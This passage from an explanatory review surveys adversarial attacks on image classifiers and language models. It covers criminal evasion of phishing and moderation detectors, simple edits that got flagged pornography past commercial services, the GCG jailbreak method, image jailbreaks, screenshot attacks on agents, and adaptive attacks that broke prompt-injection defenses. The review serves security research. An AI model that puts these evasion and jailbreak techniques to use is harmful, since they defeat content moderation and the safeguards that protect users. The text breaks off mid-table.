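leaving out constants and logarithms. About n weights are enough to memorize the labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd. That would be 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and about 190 billion for ImageNet. The theorem assumes that the data are concentrated in the sense described above, that the labels contain noise, and that the network fits them more closely than the noise would justify. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the effective d is probably much smaller. A network can also avoid the bound by not memorizing mislabeled examples. And a high Lipschitz constant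 somewhere in the input space doesn't prove that the network is fragile near real images.

Hu and colleagues' networks are a good test of the two theorems because their design keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1. On 400 ImageNet classes, going from about 64 million weights to a billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the weights without adding data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. When Hu and colleagues added generated images, a larger network did better at every radius tested. Size and data both matter, as the theorems would suggest, and neither is sufficient alone. The theorems set resource requirements but don't make a robust classifier impossible.

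### Human vision as a counterexample

People recognize objects in images that fool a network, so it seems that a robust classifier already exists. For some purposes this is true by definition, because human judgment supplies the correct labels. If no change within a perturbation budget alters what a careful person would call the image, that person's judgment is robust within the budget. Any argument that all robust recognition is impossible at such a budget must therefore be wrong.

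But people can be fooled too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled a group of neural networks, changing each pixel value by up to 32 levels. They flashed the images for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones or on controls with the same pattern of changes turned upside down, so noise alone did not explain the effect. When the picture showed neither option, the changes made people more likely to choose the label the attack had aimed for.

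In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the effect extends beyond briefly flashed images by removing the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. The effect was small and concerned a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures, in which people did not start to see cats.

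These experiments are closer to a transferred attack than to a white-box one. The researchers optimized the images against artificial networks and then showed them to people, because nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain. Transferred images can be far weaker than a direct attack, as Mądry and colleagues' results for a hardened network showed. Human vision has been tested only with transferred images, so its worst-case robustness is unknown. In the scaling study, attacks on a very robust network also confused the human labelers, which suggests that changes of 8/255 may be close to the limit of what human vision can withstand for some pictures.

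## Do real attackers use adversarial images?

Criminals do get images past classifiers, but the documented methods are mostly simple, such as cropping a logo or changing its color. A team that searched for real incidents involving gradient-based attacks reported in 2023 that it found none. In their own tests, researchers have fooled some commercial products with optimized images.

### The dispute over small changes

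Most published attacks on image classifiers make a small change to a picture that the attacker did not choose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

Real attackers usually aren't limited to making invisible changes to an image. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer only needs to deliver an advertisement and can design the image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Invisible changes might help some attackers avoid notice for longer, but they can succeed without them.

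Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that defense papers used to justify their work. The most common was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily knock the sign down or cover it with a bag, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A license plate altered to fool a traffic camera would fail as soon as a person reviewed the photograph. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well as the camera.

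An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. They can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how much such errors matter. He argued that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and small perturbations produce errors of this kind.

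Another argument for studying small changes is that an attacker who can send any image can also send a slightly altered one, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against that attacker. Goodfellow and his co-authors originally meant small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

So far, robustness to small changes has carried over poorly to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which other researchers had failed to break within its ℓ∞ budget. An attack that could change only background pixels, but by any amount, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digit also caused errors, after a median of six queries. If a defense fails against small changes, that is therefore good evidence that it hasn't solved the harder problem,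 but withstanding them is only weak evidence that it can stop an attacker who can draw on the picture.

### Phishing pages made by criminals

The best evidence about criminals comes from phishing pages, which imitate a well-known company's website to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing.

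*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type, which compares a screenshot of the page with stored pages from well-known brands. The detector treats an identical page as legitimate, flags a very similar one as an imitation, and lets a very different one through. A human analyst reviews pages that fall between very similar and very different.

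In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small part of the rest and published 100 evasive pages. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) lists cropping, masking and logo stretching among the tactics in those pages. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such tactics have been known for decades.

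This sample would not include an optimized page that worked as intended, because the detector would find it very different from the brand and let it through without sending it to an analyst. The 9,000 uncertain cases can therefore show that simple tricks are common, but they can't rule out optimized ones.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a much larger collection of 451,514 phishing pages, gathered between July 2021 and July 2023. They ran seven detectors on real pages and studied 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages lacked a logo or login form that a detector needed for its next step. Others had recolored logos, and one showed "facebook" in capital letters in a different font. A third group had logos or layouts for which a detector computed internal features close to those of legitimate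 pages. Either optimization or an ordinary redesign can produce that effect.

Criminals made these pages, but the detectors came from published research, and the criminals may never have faced them. A detector's failure therefore doesn't prove that anyone was trying to evade it. In a separate laboratory experiment, Ji and colleagues added their own optimized perturbations to logos, which also weakened the logo-based detectors. The perturbations transferred from one detector to another. So criminals could probably benefit from optimization, even if they rarely use it.

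A phishing page also has to fool its victim. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded a company's commercial detector, but did not mention phishing to them. Most of the evasive pages the company supplied were crude, and most participants easily recognized some of the crude pages used in the study. But a few well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts.

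### Stickers on traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), later tested whether such attacks work across products. They took four recent car models from popular brands and tried to keep them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

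Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks and optimized each one against two publicly available detection models. They printed the patterns, attached them to signs and drove toward the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright sun. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, detection model, car and sign. They ran each combination three times.

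The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average was 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Both successes were against one car's stop sign recognition, and the same car's speed limit function resisted all the attacks. The individual results are uncertain with only three runs each, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight.

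Part of the explanation may be how cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Making a false sign appear takes only one success. If each of n moments is independent and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, the chances are

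hiding: pⁿ and appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and ten moments, hiding succeeds 35% of the time, while a false sign is almost certain to register. Real outcomes are not independent, but the difference can still be large. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less when they accounted for this memory, even for an attacker with the model's weights.

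But sign memory can't explain all the failures, because every attack failed on the one car without it, and the car with the vulnerable stop-sign function had it. The printing was not at fault either, because the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time when Wang and colleagues repeated the original papers' tests on known models. Much of the drop probably came from attacking models that the researchers could not inspect.

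### Content moderation and face recognition

Image moderation gives attackers a stronger motive, because people want to upload forbidden pictures. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial moderation services with seven simple edits that needed no gradients or knowledge of the services. They made about 600,000 queries in all. The table gives the share of pornographic images that each service flagged at first but accepted after the edit.

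| Edit | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to grayscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swap the color channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Invert the colors | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Add random black and white pixels | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

For the last edit, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest setting that kept an image's similarity score at 0.6 or above, on a scale where 1 means identical. The damage is easy to see but leaves much of the picture's structure in place. OpenAI's service did worse on a second set of sexual, violent and self-harm images, accepting 34.7% of the flagged images after color inversion. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) found a similar weakness in the pornography detectors of Microsoft's Azure, Amazon and Google, which were vulnerable to plain Gaussian noise.

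An attacker can also exploit the image format. Some photo files contain an ordinary picture and a gain map, which sets how much to brighten each part on a high-dynamic-range screen. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes files whose ordinary picture is harmless but which show sexual content once a screen applies the map. All six moderation services in the test flagged the sexual pictures when they received them directly, but none flagged the disguised files, because the classifiers were not analyzing the picture that a viewer would see.

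Optimized perturbations have also worked on commercial products. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used them to get models that read images and text to misidentify public figures and accept sexual images. All of these were researchers' tests, so they don't show how often ordinary users evade moderation this way. Gilmer and colleagues do report that people streaming copyrighted video crop or refilm it to evade automatic detection.

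There is less evidence that attackers use adversarial images against face recognition. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that specially designed glasses can make a recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Hackers claimed in 2017 to have broken the iPhone X's face unlock. Neither is evidence of criminals using an optimized pattern, and a criminal who can use a mask or disguise has little need for one.

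### Why optimized perturbations are rare

Optimizing the noise mainly helps by causing an error with a much smaller change than random noise needs. But someone uploading a forbidden picture can make the noise many times larger instead of optimizing it. A smaller change matters mainly when a suspicious person will inspect the picture closely.

Attackers also rarely have a copy of the model they want to fool. They can develop an attack on a substitute model, but Alecci and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks worked much less reliably on the target when the two models differed in design or training data. Attackers also struggle to learn from the live system if it doesn't respond immediately. Facebook's spam detector, for example, combines several layers of checks and delays its response, so an attacker may not know which layer caught a message, or even that machine learning was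 involved.

Physical attacks face further obstacles. When an attacker prints an adversarial pattern and puts it on a stop sign, the printer changes the colors, the camera sees the sign at different sizes and angles, and the light varies. Compression can also remove faint detail from a digital image. Attackers can prepare for these changes by averaging gradients over simulated conditions, as they do against randomized defenses, but this takes more work and often requires a larger, more visible pattern. An attacker could avoid these problems by knocking over the sign instead.

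Labor may matter more than computing. One person quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues argues that the optimization takes few resources, and that most of the effort goes into building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognizable signature. A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector suggests that skilled people can do well without such a tool. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Using fewer queries did not mean finishing sooner, since the winning team was the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first.

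### What the rarity shows about safety

Inverting the colors of flagged images got 44% of them past one moderation service, which suggests that attackers avoid optimization because they don't need it, so the rarity of adversarial images in real attacks is not evidence that the classifiers are safe. The surrounding system does provide some protection, such as the cars' memory for signs, but that protection varied between products and even between two functions of the same car.

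Low stakes explain only some cases. Few people would gain anything from hiding a stop sign. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog. Academics with no malicious purpose carried out some of them, and it was unclear who else would want to. Phishing, however, is profitable, and criminals do put effort into evasion, so the availability of easier methods is a better explanation there than a lack of motive.

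Some uses of optimized images could also go undetected. A slightly altered picture looks normal, and a company can't report an attack it misses. Even when investigators have the picture, they may not be able to tell whether its maker computed a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients even though no one can prove it yet, and they call for research on forensic methods.

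The evidence suggests that attackers rarely use optimized images mainly because easier tricks work. Simple tricks appear repeatedly in criminals' own pages and succeed in tests of commercial products. The evidence does not show how rare optimized images are, and the phishing data end in July 2023. Attack code has since become easier to produce. If companies learn to stop recolored logos and noisy pictures, criminals will have more reason to try optimization, and most of the classifiers they face will have little resistance to it.

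## What changes when the target is a large language model?

Someone attacking a language model usually has a vaguer goal than someone attacking an image classifier, can send almost any input, and gets much less help from gradients. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argues that these differences make the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warns that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr had earlier broken many of the image defenses. The argument is strongest for jailbreaks and weaker when the attacker wants one specific action, such as an email sent from the victim's account. Models that accept images are also vulnerable to the older gradient attacks.

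### Goals, inputs and measurements

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers also train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions for building a bomb.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
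|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | Forbidden content, or an action the user did not want |
| Allowed inputs | Changes to a given picture within a budget, such as 8/255 | Usually any text, over any number of messages |
| Search method | Follow the gradient of the loss | Swap tokens with some help from gradients, search at random, or rely on human ideas |
| Measure of success | Compare the label with the correct one | Have a person or another model judge the reply, or check whether the action happened |
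| Repeatability | Anyone can rerun the test on the same network and pictures | Many models are closed services that change without notice |

The perturbation budget for images limits how much an attacker can change the input, so that the correct answer stays the same. Jailbreaks don't need this limit, because the developer forbids the content whatever the user types. Researchers therefore rarely limit the input, which makes it unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a user could paste in a harmful text and get the model to repeat it, but would learn nothing new.

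Some attackers can also change the model. Defending a classifier against them would make no sense, since anyone who can retrain it can ruin its accuracy. But someone with a language model's weights can train it to stop refusing, and may not care if it gets worse at other tasks. Testing whether a model resists this requires a search over its weights. Rando and colleagues point out that this search often has a thousand times more dimensions than a search over inputs.

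An attack's success is also harder to measure. Early studies often searched the reply for set phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used a list of 29 phrases typical of refusals, and counted any reply without one as a successful attack. This rule counts nonsense as a success, but counts a reply that gives full instructions and mentions that they are illegal as a failure, because "illegal" is on the list.

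Researchers now usually have another language model judge the reply. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this. Many judges treat any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. An attack may fool the judge along with the target. And if a defense filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the judge will approve most of what gets through, whether or not it is safe. People also have trouble judging replies, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

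A defense also has to leave the model useful; otherwise it could achieve safety by refusing every request. No single figure measures a chatbot's usefulness the way clean accuracy does for an image classifier, because people use chatbots for many different tasks.

Results are difficult to reproduce because many leading models run only on their developers' servers. Developers often patch an attack soon after someone reports it, so another team may be unable to confirm the original result. Replies can also vary at random. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM-2 by generating eight replies to each prompt and counting the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. If each reply had an independent 13% chance of being harmful, that rule would give a success rate of 67%.

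### Why gradients help less with text

Pixel values can change gradually, so a gradient attack can adjust all of them a little at every step, whereas a token can only be kept or swapped for another. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step from one embedding almost never lands on another real token's embedding, and the attacker can type only real tokens. Rounding to the nearest real token's embedding may undo the step or replace it with a much larger one.

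With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴, which is too many to try.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed how weak the text attacks of the time were. It tested two of them, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. Each attack added up to 30 tokens after a harmless question to make Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in only 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. These low rates could mean either that the training worked or that the attacks were poor.

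To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama", but if a square bracket was opened earlier in the text, it may close the bracket instead. They found such rare continuations by trying huge numbers of random strings, then tested whether each attack could find any string that produced the same result. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the attacks solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failures on Vicuna were therefore no evidence that it was robust, just as a stalled gradient attack had been no evidence of robustness for many image defenses.

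Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, and Zou and colleagues published one a month later. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, adds 20 tokens after the user's request and looks for the ones that make the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It minimizes

L(x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the whole prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the agreeing phrase. Once a model has started to agree, it tends to continue with the forbidden content.

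GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. At each position, the current token can be written as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all 0 except for a single 1. The gradient g with respect to this list also has one entry per token. Replacing token a with token b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the loss should change by about

g_b − g_a

This estimate treats the loss as linear, so it can be far off for a change as large as replacing a whole token. GCG therefore takes the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, for 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to measure the real loss, and keeps the best one. In 500 steps it runs the model on 256,000 candidate prompts to make 500 single-token swaps, whereas a single PGD step can change every number in a picture.

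The extra work made GCG more effective than the three methods it was compared with. When the goal was to make the model output one exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded for 88% of sentences on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that considers only one position at each step, succeeded for 25% and 3%. GBDA and PEZ, which optimized continuous stand-ins for tokens, produced none of the sentences on either model.

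Zou and colleagues also optimized a single string on 25 harmful requests at once. On 100 new requests, it worked 98% of the time against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2. Strings optimized on Vicuna and another family of open models also transferred to closed models. At least one of several strings worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to PaLM-2 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why the OpenAI models were easier to attack than Claude 2. These closed models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

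### Why people often did better

Automated attacks on image classifiers beat anything a person could draw by hand. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that the best attacks often come from human experts, and they describe optimization over text as close to random search. In a small example from GCG's own test, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, while keeping the optimized string. Nearly all of these requests then succeeded.

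People have an advantage over GCG because they can change a whole sentence and keep it meaningful, while GCG replaces one token at a time and its strings usually look like gibberish. A person can also guess why the model refused and try a different approach, such as inventing a role for it to play or spreading the request over several messages. Such ideas are hard to express in a loss function. GCG optimizes only for an agreeing first phrase, whereas a person can read the whole reply and adjust. This advantage may be shrinking, since attackers can have another language model write and revise the messages.

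### Pictures as a way into a language model

Many language models now accept images, which gives gradient attacks a continuous input again. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network converts these into the same form as token embeddings so that the language model can process them along with the text. The converted vectors don't have to match the embedding of any real token, so an attacker who controls the pixels can give the model inputs that nobody could type.

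Carlini and colleagues tried this in the same study where the text attacks had failed. They used PGD on three open systems, Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, and computed the gradient from the language model's output back to the pixels. They started from images of random noise and allowed up to 500 steps. The attack produced the chosen toxic phrase every time, even on a version of Mini GPT-4 with extra training against harmful output. The changes needed were small, although the attack did not limit their size.

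A user who wants a jailbreak can upload an image of pure noise, but a third party who hides an attack in a picture on a web page may need the picture to look normal.

An attacker may need access to only part of the system. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) made adversarial images using only the vision encoder and reported high success rates on several multimodal models. Many developers build on publicly available encoders, so an attacker may have the encoder but not the language model's weights.

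### Do image jailbreaks transfer to closed models?

Attackers don't have the weights of the leading commercial models, so they need pictures that transfer from other models. The largest early study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found almost no transfer in tests with more than 40 open models. Each attack optimized one picture to make the model answer many different harmful requests. The picture always worked on the model under attack, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. A picture optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight and none of the others.

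The picture transferred only between near copies. When two models started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data, the picture raised the second model's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. A picture made by attacking eight very similar models together brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum, unless the ninth had gone through a different sequence of training stages. An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight near copies of a commercial model.

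Later attacks did better. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attribute the earlier failures to overfitting, in which the attack finds a pattern that exploits details of one model. They rotate, resize and move the pattern at random during the search, and penalize abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. They also reward any output close in meaning to the target reply, instead of requiring an exact match. The resulting pattern is visible and contains recognizable shapes.

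Cui and colleagues ran their search on only one open model, and they report higher average success on other models than earlier gradient-based methods had. The commercial models they tested, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, are all small, cheap versions. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 38% to 53% on Gemini, depending on the set of harmful requests, compared with less than 5% for a plain attack. So image jailbreaks can transfer to some closed models, but these results don't show that one image can reliably jailbreak the strongest ones.

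### Making a model see the wrong thing

A picture can also be altered to make a model misdescribe it, and these attacks now transfer well. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change a source picture, within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, until three public vision encoders represent it much like a target picture. Their attack compares the two pictures at several late layers of the encoders, whereas earlier attacks compared only the final outputs. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search, and it favors changes that work equally well on all three, so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one. It sends no queries to the commercial models while making the picture.

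The victim model then describes both the altered source and the target, and another language model scores how similar the two descriptions are. Nie and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success.

| Budget | Commercial models tested | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 6 | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | The same 6 | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | The same 6 | 81.4% |
| 16/255 | 10, including those 6 | 77.1% |

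The ten models included GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack from 2025 averaged 36.2% on the same models with the same three encoders, so a weak attack explains much of their apparent resistance to transfer. The largest perturbation budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. A similarity score from a language model is also a loose measure.

Two other tests by Nie and colleagues have clearer right answers. The attack cut the average accuracy of six commercial models on questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. In a moderation test, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% afterward, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with reasoning set to high.

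The moderation result weakens the explanation that optimized pictures are rare in real attacks because they transfer poorly. In Alecci and colleagues' tests, adding random pixels got less than half of the flagged pornographic pictures past a service, while the optimized pictures removed about 88% of GPT-5.5's detections and more than 98% of Claude's. This comparison is rough because the pictures and systems differ, and it doesn't measure how often criminals use such attacks.

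*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar errors in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, used through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described a picture of a panda as a dog, and a picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work on the public products but not how often it does.

The two kinds of attack probably differ because of what models have in common. Every model that can describe pictures has to represent a dog differently from a pizza, and Nie and colleagues measured considerable similarity between the late layers of different encoders. A jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's refusal training, which varies between developers. That would explain why the pictures in the 2024 study didn't work any better on models that shared a vision encoder.

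### Agents that read screenshots

Some agents operate a computer using screenshots. The model receives a picture of the screen and outputs an action, such as the coordinates of the next click. Anyone who can place a picture on that screen, for example in an online shop, controls part of the model's input.

*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent built on UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a small model. The agent was asked to open the first playlist on a music site, and it did so when the page had its original pictures. When one recommended item had an optimized perturbation, the agent opened a promotional site instead. This was a single case study, but the attacker needed to control only one uploaded picture.

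Controlling an agent is harder than attacking its model alone. *MIP against Agent* (2025), which studies malicious image patches, points out that an agent has additional components and constraints that the attacker can't control. The rest of the screen may also change between when the attacker prepares the patch and when the agent sees it.

Commercial agents are better protected against this method because their weights are secret. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore use an attack that needs no gradients. They place ordinary, harmless-looking icons on the screenshot instead of perturbing pixels, and search for icons and positions that draw the agent's click away from the right place. After one success, the agent clicked the attacker's icon again in over 15% of new trials, compared with under 1% when the icons were placed at random.

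Altered images can make closed models describe them incorrectly, which suggests that perturbations could transfer to commercial agents too. But a wrong description is easier to cause than a particular click or command, and there is still little evidence that invisible changes can reliably control commercial agents.

### Can narrower problems still be measured?

Rando and colleagues acknowledge several objections to their pessimism, the most important being that some attacks on language models have goals as clearly defined as causing a wrong label. In a prompt-injection test, the attacker may want an agent to send an email that its user did not request. The test program can check the outbox, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. Attacks on where a model clicks are just as easy to score. *MissClick* (2026), which perturbs screenshots, counts a targeted attack as successful if the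 click lands inside a region chosen in advance.

This addresses the complaint about vague goals, but not the one about unlimited inputs. The attacker can still hide instructions almost anywhere in the material the agent reads and phrase them in countless ways. Even if 100 attempts produce no forbidden email, stronger attempts may still work, especially ones that adapt to the defense. Realistic test environments are also expensive to build, so many studies use simulated ones.

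Others argue that jailbreaks are simpler than adversarial images because a classifier has to label cats and dogs correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain content in every situation. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms. A user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers.

The vagueness is partly a choice. Researchers could limit attackers to a fixed number of extra tokens, as image researchers limit the size of a perturbation, but most prefer to study what real attackers can do. Zou and colleagues' test with exact sentences shows that a narrow task can be useful. It fixed the number of tokens, measured success without a judge, and clearly separated good search methods from bad ones. But a model that passed it might still fail against a simple rewording, so passing would be necessary for security but far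 from sufficient. Resistance to small pixel changes has the same limitation.

Newer models are probably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that most models still produce harmful output under a strong enough attack. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. For the first aim, a convincing example can be enough, even if nobody can define harm precisely. For the second, they favor small, formal problems. The image research had such a problem, with an exact limit on how much an attacker could change an image and an exact measure of success. Designers still overestimated their defenses for years, but other researchers could prove them wrong.

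## Do defenses for language models withstand attackers who adapt?

Most published defenses do not withstand attackers who adapt. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to twelve defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Filters that block content on a few dangerous subjects have done much better, though skilled people still get past them, usually only after many hours of work.

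Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, blame weak testing for false confidence in language-model defenses, as earlier researchers did for image defenses. Designers usually test these defenses against a fixed list of known malicious prompts. Some run a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense.

### How the attacks adapt

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method before the next round. They ran this loop in four ways.

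The gradient version was GCG, which the researchers used against only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training wrote the attacks after receiving the methods section of the defense's paper. It had five tries per session and received the target's reply and a score after each. A training algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.

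The search version did not change the weights. One language model rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The grades matter because an attacker who learns only whether an attempt worked can't recognize a near miss, so the search becomes close to random guessing. Each search could send the target up to 800 queries.

For the fourth version they held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

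Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defenses against the search attack on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, calendars and travel bookings. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, and AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the planted task. They used 80 pairings of a user's task with a malicious one.

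### Why the twelve defenses failed

Three of the defenses add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But many successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step needed to complete the user's, so emphasizing the user's task did not help. RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, uses optimization to find a prompt that makes the model refuse known attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

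Three other defenses, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model further on examples of attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Most of the successful attacks on the three defenses imitated messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues see the same weakness in these defenses as in image networks trained on ready-made adversarial examples.

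Four defenses are separate filters that inspect text entering or leaving the model. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell harmless text from known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score, and many of the texts it found read like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. Carlini and Wagner had fooled image classifiers and their detectors at the same time in much the same way.

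The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. Reinforcement learning found texts that passed this test but still redefined the main task, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, they probably came from planted text. On one model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about this check. With a description of the check, it found texts that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

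The table gives the AgentDojo results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a 70-billion-parameter model. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. The median includes only scenarios in which the search eventually succeeded.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
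| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
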